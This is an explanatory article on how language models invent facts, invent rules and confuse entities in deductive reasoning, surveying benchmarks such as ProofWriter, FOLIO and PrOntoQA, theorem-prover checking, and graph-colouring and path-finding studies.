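# Invented Facts, Invented Rules and Confused Entities in the Logical Reasoning of Language Models

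## What counts as an invented fact or rule in a derivation?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, how a passage is likely to continue. People also use these models to reason, by supplying some statements and asking what follows from them. The model replies with an argument and a conclusion. Logicians call the task deduction when the conclusion has to follow with certainty from the supplied statements. A model sometimes bases its argument on a statement that nobody supplied, or applies to one person what the text stated about another.

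### Premises, derivations and entailment

A premise is a statement that a problem supplies and the solver takes as true, whether or not it is true in the real world. Some premises are facts, meaning statements about a particular entity, such as "Erin is young". Others are rules of the form "if A, then B", which apply to any entity. "Anyone young is quiet" is a rule, and so is "all cats are carnivores", since it means "if something is a cat, then it is a carnivore". A derivation is a sequence of steps, each meant to follow from the premises and earlier steps. The simplest kind of step, called modus ponens, applies one rule to one fact. For example, "Erin is young" and "anyone young is quiet" together imply "Erin is quiet".

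The usual account of "follows from" is entailment. Premises entail a conclusion when no possible situation makes every premise true and the conclusion false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* describes a valid argument as one without a counterexample. High probability is not enough. If all swans observed so far have been white and Smoothy is a swan, Smoothy is probably white but could still be black, so the premises don't entail that Smoothy is white. Even a true conclusion is not entailed if the premises allow it to be false.

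Language models mostly write their derivations in ordinary sentences. Researchers call the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer a chain of thought. Early work used examples to prompt models to write one. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) describes prompts that contain a question ("6/3 – 1?"), a short working ("6/3 is 2. 2 – 1 is 1.") and the answer, after which the model writes its own working for a new question. Developers of reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, train them to write a long chain of thought before answering. They use reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that earn a reward. In both cases, someone can check the text line by line, and the final answer can be right even when an earlier line is wrong.

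### Three routes to the same wrong answer

Take a problem with four premises:

1. Erin is young.
2. Eric is kind.
3. Anyone young is quiet.
4. Anyone kind and quiet is trusted.

Erin is young, so she is quiet. She would be trusted if she were also kind, but no premise settles whether she is. If Eric is kind but not quiet, all four premises hold both when Erin is young, quiet, kind and trusted and when she is young and quiet but neither kind nor trusted. The premises therefore entail neither "Erin is trusted" nor its negation, so the correct answer to whether she is trusted is "unknown".

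A model can still answer "yes" by inventing a fact or a rule. An invented fact is one that a derivation uses as if given, though the premises neither state nor entail it. For example, the model may write "Erin is kind" and combine this with her quietness to conclude that she is trusted. Or it may invent the rule "quiet people are kind", infer from Erin's quietness that she is kind, and again conclude that she is trusted. An invented rule can cause more errors than an invented fact because it applies to everyone. If the problem also mentioned a quiet neighbour, the same rule would imply that the neighbour is kind and therefore trusted too.

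The remaining way for the model to reach "Erin is kind" is to treat "Eric is kind" as a statement about Erin, whose name differs from his by one letter. This is entity confusion, the use of a statement about one entity as if it were about another. An invention can produce the same line, so a person who has only that line cannot tell which of the two happened. A citation helps, if the model adds one such as "as premise 2 states". Deleting the premise about Eric and running the problem again would also help, because the line could still appear if it was a pure invention but not if it came from confusion with Eric.

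### Provable, refutable or indeterminate

Once somebody has put the premises and the steps into logical notation, a program can sort the steps mechanically. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, use a test with three outcomes. With P for the premises and S for the step:

- S is provable if P entails S.
- S is refutable if P entails "not S".
- S is indeterminate if P entails neither.

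Their checking tool, MATP, puts both questions to an automated theorem prover, a program that searches for formal proofs. The prover works by refutation. To establish that P entails S, it adds "not S" to the premises and looks for a contradiction. Should both S and "not S" come out as provable, the premises contradict one another and the tool returns an error. The four premises about Erin and Eric give these results:

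| Step | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Erin is quiet | provable | she is young, and anyone young is quiet |
| Erin is not quiet | refutable | the premises entail the opposite |
| Erin is kind | indeterminate | true in one possible situation, false in another |
| Quiet people are kind | indeterminate | Erin could be quiet without being kind |
| Erin is trusted | indeterminate | depends on whether she is kind |

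A step is unsupported if the premises do not entail it, whatever the cause. It is invented only if the derivation also presents it as given. If a model invents "Erin is kind" and then correctly infers "Erin is trusted" from it, the second statement is unsupported but not invented.

Zheng and colleagues compare each step with the original premises alone, so one invented fact or rule early in a derivation can make several later lines indeterminate. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), a study of models on familiar puzzles, uses prompts that split a step into a starting assumption and an inference. It compares the assumption with the problem text only, then checks whether the inference would hold if the assumption were true. Its labels for a faulty assumption include "unsupported assumption" and "cascading error", the latter presumably for a mistake inherited from an earlier step. The flawed derivation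 about Erin could therefore count as two bad steps under Zheng and colleagues' procedure and as one original error under that of *PHANTOM RECALL*.

Whether a fact or rule counts as invented also depends on how the problem's author wants missing information treated. For this reason, the test set in *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) has two versions. Each problem is a small, program-generated collection of facts and rules in template English, such as "Erin is young" and "If someone is young and not kind then they are big". The main collection has five parts of 100,000 questions each, and the hardest questions need five levels of reasoning. In the open-world version, a statement can be true, false or unknown. In the closed-world version, anything the solver cannot prove counts as false, much as an airline treats a person missing from the passenger list as not booked.

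Under the closed-world convention, the answer to whether Erin is kind changes from "unknown" to "no", because nothing proves that she is. "Erin is not kind" would be an invented fact in an open-world problem, but here it is a legitimate step. From this and ProofWriter's rule that people who are young and not kind are big, a closed-world solver can correctly conclude that Erin is big.

### Omissions, contradictions and invalid inferences

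A derivation can leave things out without inventing anything. Saparov and He built PrOntoQA, a test set in which a program generates a chain of three to ten categories, places an individual in one of them, and turns the result into simple sentences. Each sentence translates back into a formula, so they could reconstruct a model's proof from its chain of thought. If the premises are "Fae is a cat", "cats are carnivores" and "carnivores are mammals", a model may jump straight to "Fae is a mammal". Saparov and He class that step as valid because the premises entail it, but not as "atomic" because it skips a line. A model may also overlook a premise it needs and so answer "unknown" to a question that the premises settle.

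A new rule is not necessarily invented, either. From the same premises, a model might write "cats are mammals", which no premise states. Saparov and He call this step "broadly valid" because the premises entail it, but it combines two rules instead of applying one to Fae.

A model that writes "Erin is not young" has contradicted a premise, not just added an unsupported fact. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025), a method for checking chains of thought, labels such steps "contradiction" and reserves "ungrounded" for steps that contradict nothing but lack adequate support. Read literally, the definition above also counts a refutable statement as invented if the model presents it as given, since the premises do not entail it. The separate label is still useful because a contradiction can be shown from the problem text, whereas "Erin is kind" is compatible with every premise and might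 be true.

In an invalid inference, the model starts from statements it was entitled to use but draws a conclusion that does not follow. For example, "Erin is quiet; anyone kind and quiet is trusted; therefore Erin is trusted" uses no invented statement but drops the requirement that Erin be kind. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), a survey of checking methods, allows for this distinction between invention and invalid inference. It lists groundedness (roughly, whether a step rests on the material supplied) and validity (roughly, whether its logic is sound) as separate criteria, though one step can fail both.

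That distinction is not very firm, because any invalid step becomes valid once somebody supplies the missing rule. *The Problem of Missing Premises*, an essay on the analysis of arguments, shows how to do this for any argument. If CON is the statement that joins all the stated premises and C is the conclusion, adding the premise "If CON, then C" makes the argument valid, however bad it is. Philosophers call this added premise the associated conditional. The essay uses this result to argue against the policy of filling in arguments until they are deductively valid. Under that policy, there would be no fallacies left, and an argument could only go wrong in its premises.

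In Erin's case, the recipe turns a faulty inference into a faultless one that uses an invented rule, "if Erin is quiet, she is trusted". Other rules would also close the gap, such as "quiet people are kind", "young people are kind" or "everyone is kind". We can't tell from the gap alone which of these the model relied on, if any. PrOntoQA's own example of an invalid step is a borderline case. The chain of thought contains "Every carnivore is a cat", which reverses the given rule, "cats are carnivores". This could be an invented rule or a bad inference from a real one, and the label "invalid" covers both.

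The practical convention is to classify an error by what the derivation states. If the derivation states the extra rule as though it were given, the rule counts as invented; if it draws the conclusion without stating the rule, the step counts as an invalid inference. The drawback is that two models with the same misconception can be classified differently because one was more explicit. When a step is neither entailed nor contradicted, Feng and colleagues' VeriCoT instead prompts a language model to propose premises, from the problem text or from common sense, that would make the step follow. The step counts as ungrounded only if no adequate set is found. This makes hidden assumptions visible, but it sometimes credits a model with an assumption it never made.

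### True statements that nobody supplied

Suppose a problem states that Bob is Charlie's father and contains a rule about children who live with a parent. A model applies the rule to Charlie, relying on "a father is a parent". No premise states this, and it is indeterminate by the three-way test. But it is true, and most readers would find it odd to call it an invention.

Logicians have argued over similar cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the inference from "Peter is Greg's mother's brother's son" to "Peter is Greg's cousin". Anyone who understands the words can see that the conclusion follows, but many philosophers deny that the inference is deductively valid, because it depends on the content of family concepts rather than the form of the sentences. The entry calls it a material consequence, as opposed to a formal one. A theorem prover works only with form, so it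 treats "father" and "parent" as unrelated symbols until somebody adds a rule that connects them.

Designers of tests and checkers define invented facts and rules in incompatible ways. VeriCoT allows common-sense premises, giving "a father is a parent" as an example, and uses a language model as a judge to decide whether each one is acceptable in context. This makes it easy to add premises that a derivation doesn't need. When Feng and colleagues ran the method with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on ProofWriter, whose problems are meant to be solved from the supplied facts and rules alone, the judge rated 90.5% of the common-sense premises acceptable but only 77.4% necessary to the step they supported.

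Some tasks require the solver to add statements. *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* (2026) deals with problems whose premises entail neither the query nor its negation until the solver adds common-sense statements that do not contradict the premises. ProofWriter has a smaller task of this type, in which the solver must find a single missing fact that would make an unprovable conclusion follow. For "Erin is trusted", the right answer would be "Erin is kind". The same sentence was an error in the original problem, but it is acceptable here because the solver presents it as an addition rather than as something already given.

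*FOLIO* (Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2022) includes the background knowledge in the problem. It consists of 487 sets of premises and 1,430 conclusions, which computer science students and researchers wrote in natural English and paired with logical formulas. Each conclusion is true, false or unknown given its premises. One set lists six types of wild turkey and states that Tom is a wild turkey but belongs to none of the first five types, so Tom must be an Ocellated wild turkey. Whether Joey is a wild turkey is unknown because no premise mentions him, and a model that answered "true" might well have transferred Tom's description to him. Where the proofs needed common knowledge that the writers had left out, reviewers added it as further premises, for instance that being located in a place is transitive (a thing in a town is also in the country that contains the town).

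That policy should allow a strict test on natural prose, but only if the reviewers caught everything. Zheng and colleagues report that FOLIO still relies in places on background knowledge absent from its premises, and they name seven items with apparent labelling errors. A strict checker will mark a sensible step as indeterminate if it relies on that missing knowledge.

PrOntoQA uses made-up categories to avoid confusing invented rules with background knowledge. If a problem says that every wumpus is a dumpus, a model has no real knowledge of wumpuses to draw on, so a rule about them that is neither a premise nor a consequence of the premises can't be explained as background knowledge. The test set also includes categories that match the real world and categories that contradict it, so researchers can compare a model's reasoning with and against its prior knowledge. Its range is narrow, because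 its questions need only repeated modus ponens and its sentences don't resemble the prose of a contract or a medical record.

### Invention as a form of hallucination

People who work with language models usually call false or baseless output hallucination. In *Are Large Language Models Really Good Logical Reasoners?*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2023) note that the term typically means content that contradicts common sense or current facts. They found that this definition fits logic problems poorly, since a statement like "Erin is kind" contradicts neither. They widened it to include any use of facts that the context contradicts or does not verify. With this definition, they found hallucination in 27.46% of the failure cases of three early models, text-davinci-003, ChatGPT and Bard.

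The figure is a share of the failed cases, not of all answers. It combines invented facts with contradicted ones, and it pools deductive problems with others in which supplying a plausible missing fact was part of the task. It may also miss some entity confusion, because the study uses a separate label, "wrong selection", when models pick the wrong facts from the text or ignore necessary ones. That label applied to 33.26% of the failures. A model that attributed Eric's kindness to Erin could plausibly fall under either label. Read literally, the wider definition would also count "a father is a parent" as a hallucination in any problem that didn't state it.

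## How often do models invent facts when every premise is in front of them?

Xu and colleagues counted hallucinations only among failed answers, so their count leaves out any derivation that uses an invented fact and still reaches the right answer. This can easily happen when the only choices are "true" and "false". Three studies from 2025 looked at the derivations themselves. One translated them into logic so that a theorem prover could check each step. The other two used puzzles about networks, where anyone can check the links a model mentions against those listed in the prompt.

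### Ten models and a theorem prover

In December 2025, Zheng and colleagues reported the results of running their checking tool, MATP, on 10,830 derivations, one from each of ten models on each of 1,083 problems. Five were general models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-7B, and the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. The other five were reasoning models: QwQ-32B, o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and two smaller models trained to imitate R1.

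The problems came from ProofWriter (344), FOLIO (355) and PrOntoQA-OOD (384), a successor to PrOntoQA. Zheng and colleagues chose the problems with the longest proofs from ProofWriter (five steps) and PrOntoQA-OOD (four steps). The prompt told each model to reason step by step using only the premises, and then to answer "true" or "false". "False" meant that the premises entailed the opposite of the conclusion. The researchers left out problems whose correct answer was "unknown", so a question like whether Erin is trusted could not appear. This omission matters because an invented fact can do the most damage when the premises don't settle the question.

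MATP checks a finished derivation, whereas *LogicTrack* (2026) has a solver check each step while the model is still reasoning. MATP first splits the text into sentences and drops tentative ones such as "Wren is not necessarily a gorpus". GPT-4o then translates the premises, steps and conclusion into first-order logic, a notation for statements about "all", "some" and named individuals. Translating them in one pass helps keep the same symbol for the same word. Finally, the theorem prover Vampire labels each step true if it is provable, false if it is refutable, and unknown otherwise. If the translation fails to run, or if the prover's result for the conclusion disagrees with the known answer, GPT-4o tries again, up to three attempts.

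A derivation can consist of true statements and still prove nothing, so MATP also looks for a proof among the steps. It collects the provable ones, skipping any that the collection already entails, and asks the prover whether they settle the conclusion without further help from the premises. Together with the final answer, this gives six categories:

| Category | Final answer | Steps | Do the provable steps settle the conclusion? |
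|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | right | all provable | yes |
| T2 | right | at least one false or unknown | yes |
| T3 | right | all provable | no |
| T4 | right | at least one false or unknown | no |
| F1 | wrong | all provable | not considered |
| F2 | wrong | at least one false or unknown | not considered |

Correct answers that contain unsupported steps fall into T2 and T4. In a T2 derivation, the proof does not need the unsupported step. For example, GPT-4o had to decide whether the dog needs the bear. It wrote that the tiger eats the dog and that if someone eats the dog, the dog needs the bear. These two statements were enough to prove that it does, but GPT-4o also wrote "The dog eats the dog", which the premises did not support.

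In a T4 derivation, the conclusion may depend on the bad step. The smaller of the two R1 imitators wrote that Sally was a dumpus and then that she was a gorpus. The premises did not support the second statement. The model then correctly applied "every gorpus is a zumpus" and "every zumpus is a romrus" to conclude that Sally was a romrus. This was the right answer, so a grader who checked only the answer would have given full credit.

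The general and reasoning models had similar accuracy on PrOntoQA-OOD. This means little, because every conclusion in that test set is true and a model could score 100% by always answering "true". Their derivations differed much more. More than 96% of DeepSeek-R1's derivations were in T1, meaning that every step was provable and the proof was complete. QwQ-32B also produced valid proofs consistently. Llama 3.1 8B often reached the right answer without a valid proof. The 70-billion-parameter Llama produced more T1 derivations than the smaller general models but fewer than the reasoning models.

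The reasoning models did worse on ProofWriter, where some of their correct answers also lacked a proof (T3 and T4). Zheng and colleagues describe one ProofWriter problem that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o both answered correctly, though only GPT-4o gave a valid proof. GPT-3.5 Turbo introduced unsupported information at two steps, contradicted the premises at another, and never produced a proof.

On FOLIO, the proportion of correct answers with at least one bad step rose for all ten models. Zheng and colleagues attribute part of the rise to background knowledge that some FOLIO problems assume, and part to their own tool, so it would be a mistake to conclude that all ten models invent more when the premises are in natural prose.

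### What the "unknown" label includes

MATP gives the same "unknown" label to inventions, invalid inferences, and correct inferences that rest on an earlier invention. It would also give that label to a supposition the model makes for the sake of argument. So the T2, T4 and F2 categories put an upper limit on the number of derivations in which MATP detected an invention, but they don't show how many contained one.

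Some cases of entity confusion don't get that label. GPT-3.5 Turbo had to decide whether "Fiona is not big" was true and instead proved that Anne was big. Each step about Anne followed from the premises, so MATP found no bad step. MATP classified the derivation as T3 because no step settled the question about Fiona.

The translation can also introduce an invented rule that the model never stated. In one FOLIO problem, the premises described a pet dog called Leo, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote "A pet dog is a type of pet", which is true by definition. GPT-4o, translating for the checker MATP, turned this into "every dog is a pet". The premises did not entail that rule, so MATP marked the step as unknown and moved a faultless derivation from T1 to T2.

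Such mistakes were rare on the two test sets with simple sentences. When the translation ran, the prover's result for the conclusion matched the known answer more than 99% of the time on PrOntoQA-OOD and ProofWriter, but only 71% of the time on FOLIO. MATP failed to analyse about 1% of the derivations from each of the simpler sets and 32% of those from FOLIO. Zheng and colleagues excluded these failures from the categories, so the FOLIO results describe only the two-thirds of derivations that GPT-4o translated acceptably. Some of the FOLIO failures came from errors in its answer key, which also produce mismatches.

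To test MATP's step labels, three of the researchers labelled the steps of 600 derivations by hand. They scored MATP with macro F1, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms and gives rare labels the same weight as common ones. MATP averaged 94% on PrOntoQA-OOD, 91% on ProofWriter and 84% on FOLIO. When simply asked to label the steps, GPT-4o scored between 45% and 49%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored between 38% and 61%. Both models often rejected correct steps that needed several inferences, and they confused "false" with "unknown".

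MATP scored only 52% on DeepSeek-R1's ProofWriter derivations, below its averages. If a model makes very few bad steps, mislabelling a couple of them can sharply lower the score for a rare label, and with it the average across labels. MATP could therefore score 52% with fewer than half of its labels wrong. Still, the low score makes the count of bad steps least certain for DeepSeek-R1, one of the models that made the fewest.

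In another test, MATP sorted 200 derivations with planted errors into T1 to T4 with 99% accuracy. However, the planted false steps were negated premises, which a prover can refute outright, so the score gives little indication of how well MATP recognises statements that are merely unsupported.

### Invented edges in colouring puzzles

Puzzles about networks avoid the translation problem. Heyman and Zylberberg (2025), in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, used graph colouring. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges joining some pairs of them. The task is to give each vertex one of a fixed number of colours so that no two vertices joined by an edge have the same colour.

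Suppose a puzzle has four vertices, numbered 0 to 3, and two colours. The edges join 0 to 1, 1 to 2, and 2 to 3. Colouring the vertices red, green, red and green in order solves the puzzle. If a model invented an edge between 0 and 2, vertices 0, 1 and 2 would all be joined to one another and would need three colours. With only two available, the model would label the puzzle impossible.

The same holds for larger graphs. Each edge is a constraint, so an invented edge can rule out valid colourings and make a solvable puzzle look impossible, but it can never allow a new colouring. Overlooking a real edge may lead the model to accept a colouring that breaks the rules.

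Each edge counts as a fact about two particular vertices. The prompt lists every edge, so a model that uses an unlisted edge has invented a fact.

Heyman and Zylberberg wrote each puzzle in two ways. The "Math" version lists the edges as pairs of numbers and asks for a colouring of the vertices. The "Friends" version describes people going to a party, with sentences such as "Alice is friends with Dave". Each person will wear a shirt in one of the available colours, and nobody wants to wear the same colour as a friend. The puzzle is the same, but the "Friends" version looks less like mathematics and more like the facts about Erin and Eric.

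They tested six reasoning models from late 2024 and the first half of 2025: OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and xAI's Grok 3 Mini Beta. They ran o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and Grok at low and high. On puzzles with four vertices and two colours, every model's error rate was about 2% or lower, and most models made no errors.

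The main set had 500 puzzles, 306 of them solvable, with eight vertices, four colours and between 14 and 23 edges. Every model attempted each puzzle five times in each wording. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on more than 10% of its attempts at solvable puzzles in the Math wording and more than 20% in the Friends wording. At high effort, o3-mini and Grok made no errors in the Math wording. In 2,500 attempts each at the Friends wording, o3-mini made two errors and Grok made five.

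A model could err by giving an invalid colouring for a solvable puzzle, giving a colouring for an impossible one, or calling a solvable puzzle impossible. The last error was the most common in every case except Grok at high effort, which made only five errors in all. Invented edges would produce this imbalance, so Heyman and Zylberberg searched the models' text for them.

The researchers used programs to pick out claims about edges, then read the claims that appeared false. The programs missed some, so the counts are approximate lower limits. DeepSeek-R1, Claude and Grok exposed their chains of thought, so the researchers could search those. Gemini and o3-mini at high effort gave only an explanation with the answer, and the researchers checked only their false "impossible" answers. They did not search the output of o1-mini, or of o3-mini at lower effort, because the explanations had too little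 detail.

Every model they searched had invented edges in some responses. For each false "impossible", they then checked whether the invented edges would have made the puzzle impossible, and the answer therefore correct. This was true of 15 of Gemini's 16 false "impossible" answers in the Friends wording and 33 of DeepSeek-R1's 39 in the Math wording. At the other extreme, it was true of only 17 of Grok's 143 at low effort in the Math wording.

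These proportions range from 94% down to 12%, but much of the difference comes from how often the models made other mistakes. Each model made 1,530 attempts at solvable puzzles in each wording, and invented edges could explain false answers in about 1% of those attempts for Gemini, 2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 1% for Grok. Grok at low effort invented decisive edges at a rate similar to the other models, but it also declared puzzles impossible for many other reasons. Gemini's figure rests on few cases, and perhaps on even fewer independent ones, because some of its repeated attempts produced identical responses.

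The models also invented edges in responses that did not wrongly call the puzzle impossible. Sometimes the puzzle really was impossible, and sometimes it was still solvable with the extra edge. In many responses, the model noticed its mistake and corrected it. The 1–2% therefore covers only inventions that could have spoiled the answer, and the overall rate of invention was higher.

### A causal test based on answers alone

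When a model's text contains an invented edge, something else may still have caused the wrong answer. A chain of thought does not always accurately show how a model reached its conclusion, and an explanation written afterwards is even weaker evidence. Heyman and Zylberberg therefore devised a test that needed only the final answers. If invented edges cause false "impossible" answers, these errors should be more common on puzzles where an invented edge is more likely to change the answer.

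The researchers generated two new sets of 400 solvable puzzles, again with eight vertices and four colours, using graphs with 20 to 23 edges. Graphs this dense tightly constrain the colouring, and the researchers confirmed that each one in the first set had at least one missing edge that would make the puzzle impossible if added. They had noticed that the models tended to invent edges between the last-listed vertices, so for the second set, which they called adversarial, they kept only graphs in which adding a missing edge between vertices 6 and 7 would make the puzzle impossible.

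Errors rose from the original solvable puzzles to the dense ones, and again to the adversarial ones, for almost every combination of model and wording. The exceptions were models that made very few errors. On the original puzzles, few of the false "impossible" answers from Claude and from Grok at low effort contained invented edges that could explain them. That share grew greatly on the dense set and again on the adversarial set.

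The second increase is more informative because both new sets have the same numbers of edges, though they may still differ in difficulty. Adding an edge makes a solvable puzzle impossible only if every valid colouring gives the two vertices it joins the same colour. Vertices 6 and 7 are more likely to be such a pair in a graph that has many of them, so the selection favours graphs with many such pairs and probably few solutions. This could explain some of the extra errors.

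In earlier work, Heyman and Zylberberg had blamed the models' errors on a poor search for solutions, but their later results are evidence against this alternative. They tested it on 711 solvable puzzles with 19 or 20 edges, graded by how easily a solver could colour the vertices one at a time without going back. With the number of edges held constant, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 tended to make fewer errors on the puzzles that should have been harder. Difficulty in finding a colouring does not seem to cause these models' errors, and invented edges remain the better explanation.

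The last experiment used 500 puzzles with 12 vertices, six colours and between 47 and 56 edges. It tested only o3-mini and Grok, both at high effort, because they had made too few errors on the smaller puzzles to show a clear pattern. Their error rates were much higher than before, though still no more than a few per cent, and false "impossible" answers were again the main error. Most of these answers contained invented edges that would have made them correct if the edges were real, except for Grok in the Math wording, where only 9 of 24 did. More reasoning effort had nearly eliminated the problem with eight vertices, but it returned with these larger puzzles.

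### Invented and omitted edges in path finding

Heyman and Zylberberg did not search for omitted edges, because it is harder to detect when a model ignores an edge than when it adds one. They inferred that omissions were much less common than additions, presumably because omissions should lead to invalid colourings and the models produced few of those. A study of a different puzzle shows that this is not always true.

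*Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, October 2025) introduced DeepRD, a set of 2,220 pathfinding problems. Each prompt lists one-way edges between numbered points, and the model has to give a route from a start to a goal. In one small example, the edges run from 2 to 3, 4 to 1, 3 to 6, 5 to 4 and 5 to 3, so the route from 5 to 6 goes through 3.

The difficulty depends on how far ahead the solver must look before choosing the first step. In the example, 5 leads to both 3 and 4, and the solver needs a second round of search to find that 3 leads to the goal, so the problem has a "lookahead" of two. DeepRD's problems have lookaheads of up to 800. On an older test set, the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 99% and 96%, but Rameshkumar and colleagues calculated that its problems had an average lookahead below two. On DeepRD, every model's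 accuracy fell abruptly to zero once the lookahead was large enough, and it fell at smaller lookaheads when the start had more branches.

In some settings, more than half of the outputs from the non-reasoning models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, contained at least one edge that was not in the prompt. The rates for the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, were much lower.

The rate of invention did not always increase with difficulty. In graphs with several branches, it was high at small lookaheads, dropped almost to zero in the middle range and rose again at the largest. Rameshkumar and colleagues attribute the drop to the models increasingly giving up, either by answering that there was no path or by giving an incomplete one. Every problem had a path, so "no path" was always wrong, but it lowered the rate because it contained no edges to check. In graphs that were a single chain with no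 choices, the rate stayed near zero at moderate lengths and then climbed sharply.

To see what went wrong before the answer, the researchers read some of DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought by hand. They took 20 failures in which the model had answered "no path" and 20 in which it had given a wrong path, all from problems with a lookahead of at least 300. One chain of thought could contain several errors:

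| Error in the chain of thought | "No path" answers (of 20) | Wrong paths (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted an edge that the prompt listed | 15 | 13 |
| Overlooked one of the branches at the start | 5 | 3 |
| Invented an edge | 2 | 16 |

The most common error in the "no path" answers was leaving out an edge that was listed. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 considered the edge from 860 to 227 but then wrongly dismissed it as not listed. After such an error, the model usually reasoned correctly along the remaining branches, found that none led to the goal, and concluded that there was no path.

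Invented edges were the main error in the wrong paths, and 11 of the 20 also contained an omission. Once the model has discarded an edge on the only correct route, it can reach the goal only by inventing an edge.

An invented edge therefore leads a model to wrongly call a colouring puzzle impossible, whereas in path finding an omitted edge leads it to wrongly report that no path exists. Neither answer shows by itself that a model has invented or forgotten something, because what the answer implies depends on the puzzle.

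DeepRD also states each problem in sentences, which is closer to ordinary deduction. Each edge becomes a rule about made-up attributes, such as "If someone is imuack then they are detmi", so an invented edge would be an invented rule. The model has to name the next step in a proof about a particular person. Accuracy collapsed at smaller lookaheads than in the numbered version, and with two or four branches it settled near random guessing. But the researchers asked for only one step of each proof, and they measured invented edges only in the numbered version, so they give no rate for invented rules.

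### What the three designs can count

| Design | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| MATP on logic problems | unsupported steps in both right and wrong answers | which of those steps are inventions |
| Graph colouring | invented edges, and whether they could explain a false "impossible" | omitted edges, and reasoning that the developer hides |
| DeepRD path finding | outputs with at least one invented edge, plus omissions in 40 hand-read failures | invented rules in the version written in sentences |

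These figures can't be used to rank models because they measure different things. In some DeepRD settings, more than half of the outputs from non-reasoning models contained an invented edge, whether or not it affected the answer. On solvable colouring puzzles, which used much smaller graphs, 1–2% of reasoning models' attempts ended in a false answer that invented edges could explain. The hand-read failures don't give a rate, since the researchers chose them because the model had failed.

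The graph studies define an invented fact more clearly, because an edge is either on the list or not, and nobody has to decide whether "a father is a parent" should count as given. But their prompts don't look much like the texts people usually reason about. MATP handles sentences and more varied rules, but its results are least dependable on FOLIO, where the sentences are most natural.

All three studies nevertheless find that models invent facts even when the prompt contains every premise, and that a correct answer can hide these inventions. Where the studies compare reasoning models with general ones, the reasoning models invent facts less, or at least produce fewer unsupported steps.

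### Models released in 2026

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of any of the three designs on models released in 2026. The rates above describe models that their developers have since replaced, and nobody has directly measured how far those rates still apply. Several newer studies use similar puzzles but measure something else.

*Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, February 2026) tested models, most of them from 2025, on 2,700 graphs with up to 160 points, drawn from real networks such as airline routes and Wikipedia links. The researchers used o3-mini to classify the errors in wrong answers and checked a sample by hand. One type, "graph memorization errors", covers failures to keep an accurate picture of the graph. It reached 42.6% in non-reasoning models, and the reasoning model Qwen3-32B had more than 21%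 in two of the three groups of tasks. This type would include both invented and forgotten edges, so these percentages don't measure how often models invent facts.

*How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (May 2026) also gave models long lists of edges. It tested GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2, but its main measure was the average rate of wrong answers.

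The closest thing to an update is *GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, October 2026), which tested eight models from the GPT-5.6, Gemini 3 and Qwen3.5 families on citations between real scientific papers. The prompt mixed descriptions of papers and their reference lists with irrelevant text, and was up to 200,000 tokens (word fragments) long in most experiments. A typical question asked whether a chain of citations connected two papers. The papers were recent enough that the models should not have known them from training.

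Accuracy fell as the chains grew longer. When the connection ran through 16 or 32 papers, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models answered "no" to almost every yes-or-no question and did no better than chance. Gemini 3.8 Flash held up best, with 83–87% accuracy across all question types for chains of up to 16 papers and 59% for chains of 32.

Tran and Saparov scored answers and did not count invented citations, but the types of wrong answers give a hint about whether models invented them. An invented citation could connect two unconnected papers and so produce a false "yes". In one experiment with 100 yes-or-no questions, GPT-5.6 Luna and the smallest Qwen3.5 model correctly answered "no" for every unconnected pair but found only 32% and 28% of the real connections, respectively.

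Another experiment supports the same reading. The two models did fairly well on multiple-choice questions where exactly one of four papers was connected to the starting paper. Adding a fifth option, that none was connected, lowered their scores from 68% to 14% and from 72% to 15%. The models also wrote only about half as much before answering, and seem to have stopped searching once a negative answer was available.

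This looks more like DeepSeek-R1's "no path" failures than like its invented routes. But it is weak evidence that newer models invent less, because a model that answers "no" by default will rarely give a false "yes", even if it invents facts in its reasoning. Of the eight models, only Gemini 3.8 Flash leaned towards "yes" on the long chains, so its false connections would be a good place to check whether invented citations caused any of these errors.

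## Why do models add facts and rules that were not given?

In the graph and citation puzzles, the prompt contained everything the models needed, so missing information can't explain why they added more. Experiments point to four other explanations, some better supported than others. A model may draw on knowledge stored during training, or it may solve a similar, familiar problem instead of the one in the prompt. It may supply a fact because a rule can't apply without it. Or it may answer because its training rewarded answers more than "cannot be determined". A single invented line may have more than one of these causes.

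### Knowledge from training

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns from a huge collection of text and retains many of the statements in it. If a conclusion matches one of those statements, the model may accept it regardless of the premises.

McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, tested this on three models of the time: LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B. Each question gave a premise and a hypothesis and asked whether the first entailed the second. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas". The researchers then replaced the verb phrase in each premise with a random one, so that the premise became "George Bush resided in Texas". The hypothesis is still true, but it no longer follows. A model that relied only on the premise would reject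 nearly all the new pairs. (In a manual check, about 10% turned out to be real entailments by accident.)

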